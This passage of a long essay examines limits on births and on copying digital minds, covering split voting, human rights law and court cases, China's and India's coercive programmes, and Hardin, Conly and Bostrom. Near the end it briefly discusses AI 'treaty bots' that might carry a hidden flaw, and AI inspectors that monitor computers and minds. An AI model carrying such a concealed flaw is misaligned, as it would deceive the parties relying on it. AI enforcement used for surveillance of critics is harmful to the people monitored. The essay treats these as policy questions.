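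In the example, Ben's 81 descendants would share one vote, and Ada's heir would have one. Nobody could gain power by having more children or copies. But one person out of 82 would control half the votes, which most people would no longer call a democracy. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a proposal by Hanson to give more votes to digital minds that run faster. This would stop people from gaining influence by running many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour those who could afford to run fast.

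The Osage used a system much like split votes for most of the twentieth century. Only people who owned part of a headright could vote in tribal elections, and each ballot counted in proportion to the voter's headright. By the early 2000s most Osage could not vote. Congress confirmed in 2004 that the Osage could decide their own membership and form of government, and in 2006 they adopted a constitution that gave every adult member an equal vote. The new majority left the headrights with their owners, but federal law protected those rights, so the majority could not have redistributed them by vote alone.

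## Does human rights law allow limits on births?

A permit scheme would directly stop people from having children they want, and the parental endowment rule would stop anyone who could not afford the endowment. Human rights law forbids forced sterilisation and forced abortion, and UN committees reject compulsory family limits of any kind. But courts have allowed governments to pay nothing extra for additional children, and no international court has ruled on a tradable birth permit.

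### From founding a family to choosing its size

Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), the first document in the United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights*, gives adults the right to marry and "found a family". It doesn't mention how many children they may have. Utrecht University's *Article 16* explains that people at the time saw marriage as the condition for starting a family, and the family as a building block of society.

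Twenty years later, at a conference in Tehran, governments proclaimed in the United Nations' *Final Act of the International Conference on Human Rights* (1968) that parents have a basic right to determine "freely and responsibly" the number and spacing of their children. According to UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights*, this was the first global agreement to affirm the right. Fear of overpopulation was widespread at the time, as the historian Roman Birke describes in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*. In a resolution at the same conference, the governments also warned that rapid population growth in some areas made it harder to provide food, housing and education, and so impaired human rights.

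| Text | Who holds the right | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, article 16 (1948) | Men and women, with no mention of number | No, but later treaties repeat the right to found a family |
| Proclamation of Tehran (1968) | Parents | No |
| Women's convention, article 16(1)(e) (1979) | Women, on equal terms with men | Yes, if they have joined |
| Cairo programme (1994) | All couples and individuals | No |
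| Disability convention, article 23 (2006) | People with disabilities, on equal terms with others | Yes, if they have joined |

About 190 states have joined each of the two conventions in the table, but the United States has ratified neither. MUVS's *The human right to family planning* points out that the Tehran text gave the right only to "parents". A 1974 UN plan extended it to all couples and individuals, which would matter to someone who wanted to use an artificial womb without a partner.

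The binding text of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) gives women "the same rights" as men to decide on the number and spacing of their children. Read literally, this would let a government impose a one-child limit that applied equally to both sexes. The committee that monitors the convention rejects this reading, and wrote in General Recommendation 21 that decisions to have children must not "be limited by spouse, parent, partner or Government". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 1990 that family planning policies should not be "discriminatory or compulsory".

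Lawyers disagree about how much these statements add, because the committees interpret treaties but can't amend them. Some scholars think CEDAW contains the only binding right to choose family size. The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *Beijing and International Law* (2005), argues that the committees' regular recommendations remove any doubt that binding treaties protect reproductive rights more broadly. The committees would criticize a state that imposed a compulsory limit on births, but a national court might still uphold the limit.

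### Does "responsibly" allow a limit?

A government that wanted to limit births could point to the word "responsibly", which appears in every text in the table except the Universal Declaration. The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development*, which governments adopted in Cairo in 1994, gives this argument some support. Under it, people exercising the right should consider the needs of "their living and future children" and their responsibilities towards the community. Someone who drew on a common pool to raise 50 children would arguably fail to do so.

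But governments agreed in the Cairo programme that "any form of coercion has no part to play" in family planning. They accepted demographic goals as legitimate in development policy, but ruled out imposing them on family-planning workers as targets or quotas. They encouraged states to rely mainly on education and voluntary measures rather than incentives and disincentives. The more natural reading is that parents should decide responsibly and the decision remains theirs.

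### How courts test a restriction

Governments may restrict many human rights if they can justify it. A court first asks whether the restriction has a clear basis in law and serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting the economy or other people's rights. The government then has to show that the restriction is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the burden on the individual. The government must also have good reasons for treating any group differently.

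*Dickson v. United Kingdom* (2007) shows how the European Court of Human Rights applies the test to having children. Kirk Dickson was serving a life sentence for murder, and his wife would probably be too old to conceive by the time he got out. The government allowed prisoners to use artificial insemination only in exceptional circumstances, and refused the couple's request. The judges accepted that the government could consider the welfare of a future child and public confidence in the prison system. They still ruled for the couple by 12 votes to 5, because under its policy the government never properly weighed their interests against these concerns. The same objection would apply to a birth limit without exceptions.

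Protecting everyone else's income would probably count as a legitimate aim, but a government would find it much harder to prove that limiting births was necessary. At 1% population growth, the worked example's endowment lasts 2,000 years, so the government could hardly claim that it had to limit births now. It would also have to explain why milder rules, such as inherited shares, would not protect other people well enough. The case for limiting copying would be stronger, since a basic income open to copies could fall short within 18 months.

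### Forced sterilisation and abortion

The US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma could sterilise people convicted of three serious crimes, but its law exempted embezzlers. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens and committed two armed robberies. The court struck down the law because it treated thieves and embezzlers differently. The ruling left open whether a state could sterilise people under a more even-handed law. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the court had allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman whom officials called "feeble-minded", and it has never formally overruled that decision.

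The European Court of Human Rights went further in *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011). Hospital staff had told a Roma woman in labour that another pregnancy could kill her or the baby, and she signed a sterilisation form. The court held that sterilising her violated the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. That ban has no exceptions, so a government can't defend forced sterilisation by showing that resources are scarce. The same reasoning would apply to forced abortion.

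Signed consent is not always valid, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights explains in its summary of *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026). Under a programme that began in 1996, Peru sterilised more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men, many of them without valid consent. Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, went to a local health post in June 1997 for dental care. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have her tubes tied. She signed a form two days before the operation. During the operation she had a severe allergic reaction, which the health post had no equipment to treat, and she died 19 days later.

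The court ruled that this was forced sterilisation because staff had pressured her and had not properly explained the risks or the alternatives. It also found that officials earned incentives for recruiting women, and that they offered women benefits or warned them of unproven health risks. Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial* (2025) notes that this was only the court's second case on forced sterilisation, and its first on a widespread state policy. In the earlier case, *Caso I.V. vs. Bolivia* (2016), the court found a violation of the right to found a family. A government that offered poor people a larger dividend in return for sterilisation would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if everyone signed a consent form.

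Forced limits can also be international crimes. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court makes enforced sterilisation a crime against humanity if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Under the Genocide Convention, preventing births within an ethnic or religious group is genocide if the aim is to destroy the group. A government worried about the growth of the Amish or the Haredim would have to take particular care that its rules did not single them out.

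### A fine for extra children

A fine doesn't touch anyone's body, so its legality depends more on its size and on who pays. A government could argue that a fine doesn't force parents to limit births because they may have the child and pay, as they would a tax. That argument is plausible for a small charge but not for one that would ruin the family.

American asylum law draws a similar line. Since 1996, it has treated people who fled forced abortion or sterilisation as victims of political persecution. In *Li v. Attorney General* (2005), a federal appeals court held that economic penalties could also be persecution if they were severe enough. Li described a fine of about a year and a half's salary, along with the loss of jobs and benefits. But persecution is a demanding standard, so a smaller fine could violate human rights without amounting to persecution.

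Some domestic courts have accepted penalties for large families. In *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003), India's Supreme Court upheld a law that barred people with more than two children from village office. In *State v. Oakley* (2001), the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted four to three to uphold a probation condition very close to the parental endowment rule. David Oakley, a father of nine, had intentionally failed to pay child support, and the condition barred him from having another child unless he showed that he could support all his children. The judges relied on the fact that he had committed a crime and could have gone to prison instead, so the same condition would be much harder to justify for people who had broken no law.

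A fine can also punish the child. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires governments to protect children from punishment for what their parents do.

### A tradable permit

No court decision settles whether tradable permits would be legal, so their status has to be inferred from the law on other measures. Much would depend on the penalty for having a child without a permit. A scheme that imposed sterilisation would be illegal, but if the penalty were a fine, courts would probably examine it much as they would any other fine.

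Trading would make a limit easier to defend because it would be less severe than a ban: people who badly wanted another child could buy a permit. But the burden would then depend on wealth, and the main treaty on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of "property". A government might reply that larger homes cost money too, and nobody thinks housing prices violate poor people's right to have children, but the government would be creating the shortage of permits on purpose.

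Courts might also ask whether poor people sold their permits freely. Selling a permit is less serious than sterilisation because the seller can buy another later, but someone who sold because they were desperate for money might never be able to afford another. Banning people from selling their last permit would reduce this problem. A national court might accept a scheme with that protection and a generous free allowance, but the UN committees would very likely still call it compulsory.

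### A dividend that does not rise with family size

Governments have the most freedom when they decline to pay more for additional children. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's limit of $250 a month in welfare per family, however many children the family had. In 2021, the British Supreme Court upheld a rule that generally restricted child tax credit to two children, accepting that it affected more women than men but finding it justified. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child nevertheless called for the rule to be abolished in 2023, and in November 2025 the British government announced that it would end the two-child limit.

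Both governments defended their limits partly by comparing families on benefits with families who lived on wages. Maryland also wanted to encourage parents to work. Neither reason would make sense in a fully automated economy, where almost nobody could earn a living. A government would have to argue directly that it needed to protect the endowment, and deal with families who had no other income. If two parents received $40,000 each and nothing for their children, a family of four would have $20,000 per person, and a family with 50 children would have about $1,500 per person.

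The children would then have claims of their own. Under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, states must, within their means, help parents provide an adequate standard of living. A very rich society could not easily claim that it lacked the means. Paying for food and care directly, instead of giving the parents more cash, would weaken the incentive to have more children, but the endowment would still bear much of the cost.

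A cap would also do little for a fixed endowment if those children received full dividends as adults. To save more, a government would have to exclude some adults permanently, perhaps because they were their parents' third child. Courts have never approved anything comparable, and the treaty on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of "birth". A government could probably cap what parents receive, but it probably could not legally deny their adult children an income that everyone else receives.

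### Pressure to have more children

The same right protects people who want fewer children than their government would like. In 2021, Iran passed a law that restricted access to abortion, contraception and voluntary sterilisation to raise the birth rate. Independent UN experts called for its repeal. In its 2025 report on fertility, the UN Population Fund warned that coercive responses to falling birth rates, including fertility targets, were largely ineffective and could violate human rights.

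UN bodies have criticised coercion to reduce births just as strongly. In 2022, the UN human rights office found credible indications that China had violated reproductive rights in Xinjiang by enforcing family planning coercively. In October 2024, the CEDAW committee ruled against Peru in a complaint by five other women who had been forcibly sterilised under the 1990s programme.

### Must the state help people have children?

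The right to choose family size entitles people to some help. Under CEDAW, women must have the "information, education and means" to exercise it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 22 on the Right to sexual and reproductive health* (2016) treats reproductive health as part of the right to health. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* goes further by requiring states to give disabled parents appropriate assistance in raising their children. These duties mainly concern healthcare, contraception and practical support, and none of them requires a government to provide another $40,000 a year whenever someone decides to have a child.

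Human rights law is less clear on whether states must provide fertility treatment. The US National Council on Disability argued in *Pursuing Parenting Rights* (2012) that the disability convention covers access to assisted reproduction, although article 23 does not mention it. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court struck down a complete ban on IVF and ordered Costa Rica to gradually make it available through public healthcare. The European Court of Human Rights has left governments more freedom. In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), it accepted that couples' use of assisted reproduction falls under the right to private life, but allowed Austria to ban IVF with donated eggs or sperm.

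### Artificial wombs, hundreds of children and copies

No court has yet had to decide whether anyone has a right to use a full artificial womb. The IVF cases suggest that a complete ban on a safe device would be hard to defend before the Inter-American Court, especially if the person challenging it could not carry a pregnancy. European governments could probably restrict it more freely, at least while they disagreed about its ethics.

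The treaties also set no maximum number of children. The closest court decision may be from 2023, when a judge in The Hague forbade a man who had fathered at least 550 children from donating sperm to any new parents. The judge weighed the donor's right to private life against the rights of the parents and children. The man had misled parents about how many children he had, and the children had hundreds of half-siblings and faced a risk of accidental incest. The decision was not based on resources, but similar reasoning could support a limit on someone who wanted 100 children from artificial wombs. That person would already have had many chances to exercise the right to found a family, and each additional child would get less of the parent's attention.

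The Universal Declaration gives the right to found a family to "men and women", and no court has decided whether an emulation is either, or whether copying oneself counts as founding a family. Cloning is the nearest comparison. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. Emulations have no genes, so the wording would not cover them, but the protocol shows that governments can ban one method of reproduction while leaving others open.

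A limit on copying would be easier to justify than a limit on births, since a government could enforce it by controlling hardware instead of people's bodies. But the government would have to act before a copy existed, because if the law recognized the copy as a person, deleting it would be killing someone.

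## Would people accept limits, and could limits hold?

Voters might reject a limit on births or copies even if courts allowed it. Even if most people accepted one, a small group that ignored it could outgrow them.

### Hardin's commons

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the classic argument for compulsory limits in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so each keeps adding cows until they have ruined the pasture. Hardin thought the welfare state had created a similar problem. In his view, family size would be nobody else's business if parents had to feed their children from their own resources, but when the public supports every child, families that multiply take a growing share from the rest. A per-head dividend would be much like the public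 support he described.

Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would work. If a government asks people to have fewer children, those who ignore the request will produce a larger share of the next generation. If their children resemble them, the people who respond to such requests will gradually disappear. He therefore proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and compared it to taxes, which people accept because a voluntary system would favour the selfish.

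World fertility has fallen by more than half since Hardin wrote, mostly without coercion, so the selection he worried about, in favor of people who ignore limits on having children, has been too slow to matter yet. His argument is much stronger for copying, because a few people who refused to limit it could undo everyone else's restraint within two years.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had shared pastures and fisheries for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let citizens send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. This resembles the parental endowment rule. Törbel shows that people can accept such a limit for a long time, at least in a village where neighbours can count each other's cows and keep outsiders off the pasture.

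### Is there a right to a second child?

The philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) argues in *One child* that couples have no right to more than one child. Even if a decent life requires raising a child, she argues, one is enough, just as a right to food doesn't include lobster and champagne. She also denies that a general right to live as we choose covers larger families, because that freedom doesn't extend to causing devastating harm. She expected such harm in a world of 11.2 billion people.

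Conly opposes forced abortion and sterilisation. She argues by analogy that although a trespasser has no right to be there, a landowner may not shoot them, even if nothing else would stop them. She would instead use education, better access to contraception, and taxes or fines.

The review *Sarah Conly, One Child* points out that Conly's conclusion depends on overpopulation being harmful. A second child would do almost no harm to resources that could support 460 million times today's population. For many centuries, then, her argument would give no reason to restrict ordinary families, but it could soon apply to someone whose copies doubled every month.

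Conly accepts that some parents would pay the fine and have another child anyway. She thinks a birth limit could work like laws against theft, which are useful even though they don't prevent every theft. But thieves don't normally pass on a tendency to steal. If people who break a birth limit pass on the wish to break it, even a very small number of violations can eventually defeat the limit. With human births this might take centuries, which leaves time to change the rules.

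### What the baby reactor shows

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a biochemical reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Its users have the same rights and wishes as parents today and differ only in how fast they can have children. If we would still restrict the reactor, then our tolerance of unlimited families depends partly on how slowly humans reproduce.

Shulman and Bostrom use the example to test whether limits on digital minds would be fair. A rule passes if we would accept it for humans who could multiply as fast as digital minds. A limit on copying can pass without implying that copies matter less than other people. The example does not support limits on ordinary births, which have been manageable because humans reproduce slowly.

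The comparison is imperfect, since we might object to the reactor mainly because nobody could love and raise hundreds of babies, whereas a copied adult needs no parents. But a concern about money would remain even if every reactor baby had a devoted robot carer.

### The value of people who would never exist

A limit also prevents lives that might have been good. On the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, this is a serious loss. Suppose that a person's well-being is ln(c/m), where c is what they consume and m is the level at which life is just worth living. If N people share a fixed income R equally, total well-being is

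N × ln(R / (N × m)).

Total well-being is greatest when each person has about 2.7 times m. If m were 3.7 kilowatts, the best population in the worked example would be 4 × 10^18 people with 10 kilowatts each. Their total well-being would be about 20 million times that of today's 8.3 billion people sharing the same endowment. On this view, it would be a disaster either to cap the population at present numbers or to let it grow until life was barely worth living.

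The total view also gives little reason to spend the human endowment on more humans. If digital minds turn resources into well-being more efficiently, someone who wants the largest total should create them instead, and policy C already gives digital minds 99.99% of resources. Bostrom and Shulman add that, on the total view, it doesn't matter when or where good lives occur. A temporary limit would therefore sacrifice little if it made a larger and happier population possible later.

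Other views give less weight to people who would never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, there is no duty to have children, and the burden on existing people counts against having them. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people find hard to accept. Milder versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Some philosophers also hold that preventing miserable lives matters more than creating good ones, which would be a reason to stop population growth well before the Malthusian condition.

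### China's birth limits

China tested compulsory limits on a larger scale than any other country. In the early 1970s, officials began pressing couples to marry later, space out births and have no more than two children. Gizmodo's *Did China's One-Child Policy Actually Reduce Population?* describes "shock attacks" in which medical teams went through the countryside inserting contraceptive coils, sterilising people and performing abortions.

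In 1980 the Chinese government told most couples to stop at one child. From the mid-1980s, many provinces let rural couples have a second if the first was a girl, and many ethnic minorities could have more. Only about a third of the population lived under a strict one-child rule.

Enforcement was often brutal. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people. Parents who broke the rules could lose their jobs and be fined several years' income. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei, who was seven months pregnant, to have an abortion after her family failed to pay 40,000 yuan. Even so, many parents hid births. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the rules. Without papers, they had difficulty attending school or seeing a doctor.

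Chinese officials claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), the sociologist Martin Whyte and two colleagues reply that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy began. They also argue that rising incomes, education and urbanization would have kept reducing births without any campaign.

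Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, defended a figure close to the official one. Using fertility declines in other countries, he estimated that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015 without any restrictions since 1971. The lower figure comes from a comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme, and the higher one from a group of 16 countries. Using the 16 countries, he attributed 400 million to the one-child programme alone. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reported that some demographers were so angry that they asked the journal to withdraw the paper. Therese Hesketh, a global health researcher, told Gizmodo that the true number was somewhere between 100 and 400 million.

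The figure of 400 million is probably too high for the one-child policy itself, because China's economy grew much faster than those of the comparison countries. Thailand's fertility fell from over five children per woman to about two between 1970 and 1990 without birth quotas. But China's earlier campaign was also coercive, so coercion could have had a large effect even if the effect after 1980 was small.

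The limits also contributed to a shortage of girls. Normally about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, but in China the ratio reached about 120 in the 2000s. Conly blames sexism rather than small families, and points out that India has a skewed ratio without a one-child rule, but sexism is only part of the explanation. In *China's Excess Males, Sex Selective Abortion, and One Child Policy* (2009), Zhu, Lu and Hesketh found that the ratio in 2005 was nearly normal for first births but about 143 for second births. Many parents who had a daughter and could have only one more child made sure it was a boy. A limit on births can therefore make an existing prejudice much more harmful.

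When China relaxed its one-child policy, few couples responded. In late 2013 the government allowed a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, but only around a million had applied by the end of 2014. All couples could have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose briefly to about 18 million in 2016, then fell to roughly eight million in 2025. By the time the limit was relaxed, most people no longer wanted larger families, which supports the view that ordinary births may not need a limit.

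### India's sterilisation drive

India's government tried to limit births by coercion during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, promoted mass sterilisation. States set quotas, and officials who missed them could lose pay. Some people had to show a sterilisation certificate to get a loan, a plot of land or a licence, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors performed about 8.3 million sterilisations, mostly on men, in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

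In the election of March 1977, Gandhi's Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154, and she and her son both lost their own. Voters were also angry about censorship and arrests, but the regional results suggest that sterilisation mattered. Congress won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, a northern state where the drive had been especially harsh, but won 41 of 42 in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The following year, sterilisations fell below one million, and later governments avoided open compulsion.

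### What people tell pollsters

People sometimes approve of limits. In a 2008 Pew survey, 76% of Chinese respondents supported the one-child policy. The sample was disproportionately urban, though, and some people may have been reluctant to criticise the government. Many wanted small families anyway, so they gave up little under the policy.

Limits on payments can be popular in democracies too. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 60% of Britons wanted to keep the two-child limit on benefits, while fewer than a quarter wanted to abolish it. Most supporters of the limit would never lose money because of it. In an automated economy, nearly everyone would live on such payments, so a limit might lose much of its support.

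### When a small group opts out

A popular limit can still fail if it doesn't cover everyone. If 0.1% of humanity ignored it and grew by 3.5% a year, they would outnumber the rest after about 200 years, even if the rest kept their population constant. If they were emulations whose number doubled every month, it would take about ten months.

Such a group can grow even if many members leave. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America whose women had nine children on average and whose numbers rose despite high rates of defection. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so a group that opts out may later change its mind.

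Settlers in space would be harder to influence. Bostrom and Shulman expect a society with access to space resources to dwarf societies without it, which could leave the smaller societies powerless in a conflict. They think existing property arrangements won't be stable because most of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth. A limit that applied only on Earth would therefore cover a shrinking part of humanity.

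### Wei Dai's list

Hanson has argued that most people will probably end up near subsistence in the long run. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* with a list of six ways to avoid this.

| Scenario | What keeps people out of poverty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One authority limits population everywhere | It could become a tyranny |
| Strong security | Communities limit their own numbers and keep others out | People outside may still be poor |
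| Non-human capital | Nations that spend too much on people and too little on machines lose power | It fails if extra people are cheap or useful |
| Unlimited growth | The economy never stops growing | Known physics implies a limit |
| Selfish memes | Ideas keep diverting people from having children | Selection favours people who resist them |
| Disasters | War, disease or something else keeps numbers down | Many people die early |

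Hanson replied that strong security would protect nations that limited their numbers but would not keep the world's median income high, because most people might live elsewhere. Dai answered that security could keep the median high if something else led most nations to adopt limits. The prosperous nations would still have to turn away the poor. Hardin defended doing so in a 1974 essay on "lifeboat ethics", but many people would find it intolerable.

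Dai's idea about non-human capital is more promising in a fully automated economy, though Hanson dismissed it at the time. If machines do all the work and fighting, a country with a hundred times as many people is not a hundred times as strong. It has more people to support, which leaves less to spend on machines. A sect with large families could outnumber everyone else without being able to take anything from them, unless it gained a share of the votes or a claim on shared resources.

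One commenter compared a society to a body, whose cells stop dividing when they receive certain signals. Some cells mutate and ignore the signals, but the immune system kills most of them. A society might contain runaway growth indefinitely if it could add controls faster than people found ways around them. The analogy is a little alarming, because controls that worked like an immune system could violate people's rights.

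### Bostrom's case for global coordination

Bostrom's solution to the opt-out problem is a singleton. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but Bostrom explains in *What is a Singleton?* that they don't have to be bureaucratic world governments. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a set of self-enforcing global rules. *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, discusses two other ways to stop competition from deciding the future: strong coordination between separate powers and weapons that favour defence.

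Bostrom and colleagues want the world to be able to create a singleton, or to introduce intensive surveillance, if a catastrophe would otherwise follow, but they don't recommend a singleton in all circumstances. Coordination matters most when copies work for a living. A country that banned such copies would lose business to countries with cheaper labour, so each country would have a reason to allow them.

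Bostrom and Shulman also suggest "treaty bots", AIs that would permanently enforce an agreement. A copy on every departing starship could enforce a population limit light-years from Earth. Rival powers could build the bots together, but one side might hide a flaw that the other lacked the skill to find. A mistake in the treaty itself could be impossible to correct.

### Who inspects the computers?

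A ban on copying digital minds would require much more surveillance than most other bans. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern any hardware that could run a digital mind, including private computers, both to limit population and to prevent people from secretly imprisoning or torturing such minds.

They propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check what it did. But cryptography might make some activity easier to hide. A mind that could run on one H100 would use 700 watts, less than many kettles, and would be easy to hide in a house. One that needed a thousand chips would use 700 kilowatts, and the authorities could probably find it from its electricity use.

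The inspector's forgetfulness protects people only while the law is decent. A government that wanted to find its critics could order the same inspector to look for them. The danger is greater for uploaded people, because searching the computer they live in could mean reading their thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may have to monitor what happens inside a mind, because a powerful AI could create and abuse other minds there.

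Such a government might also be impossible to remove. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination technology could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated security would let a regime survive without support from the public or the elite. If the regime were a singleton, there would be no other country to flee to or get help from. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of automated police and armies. This would reduce the danger but also make the limit easier to block.

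### Refusing to pay

A government can protect a common pool simply by refusing to pay for children or copies, without preventing anyone from having or making them.

| Measure | What the authorities must know | What they do to people who break the rule | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on births | Who is pregnant or has a child | Fine the parents, or use force | Hidden births |
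| Limit on copying | What runs on every capable computer | Stop or seize the hardware | Small, hidden computers |
| No extra payments | Who is already entitled to a payment | Nothing | False claims |

Copies who hid from the authorities couldn't collect a dividend, so they would cost the pool nothing. The authorities would need a reliable register of everyone entitled to payments, but they wouldn't have to search anyone's home or mind. They also wouldn't need the rest of the world to cooperate, since a distant settlement could grow as fast as it liked without receiving a larger share.

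Limits are hard to enforce on people who have nothing. Hardin's commons exists because a decent society won't let children starve for their parents' choices, and a government that refused to pay for a baby would have to find someone else to feed it. An emulation that ran out of money could be in less danger, because the government could pause it and store the file for far less than it costs to run. If someone later paid for the hardware, the emulation could wake up without noticing the delay, though its friends might be gone. But a paused person has lost control over whether they ever live again, and millions of them in storage would put growing pressure on the government to open the pool.
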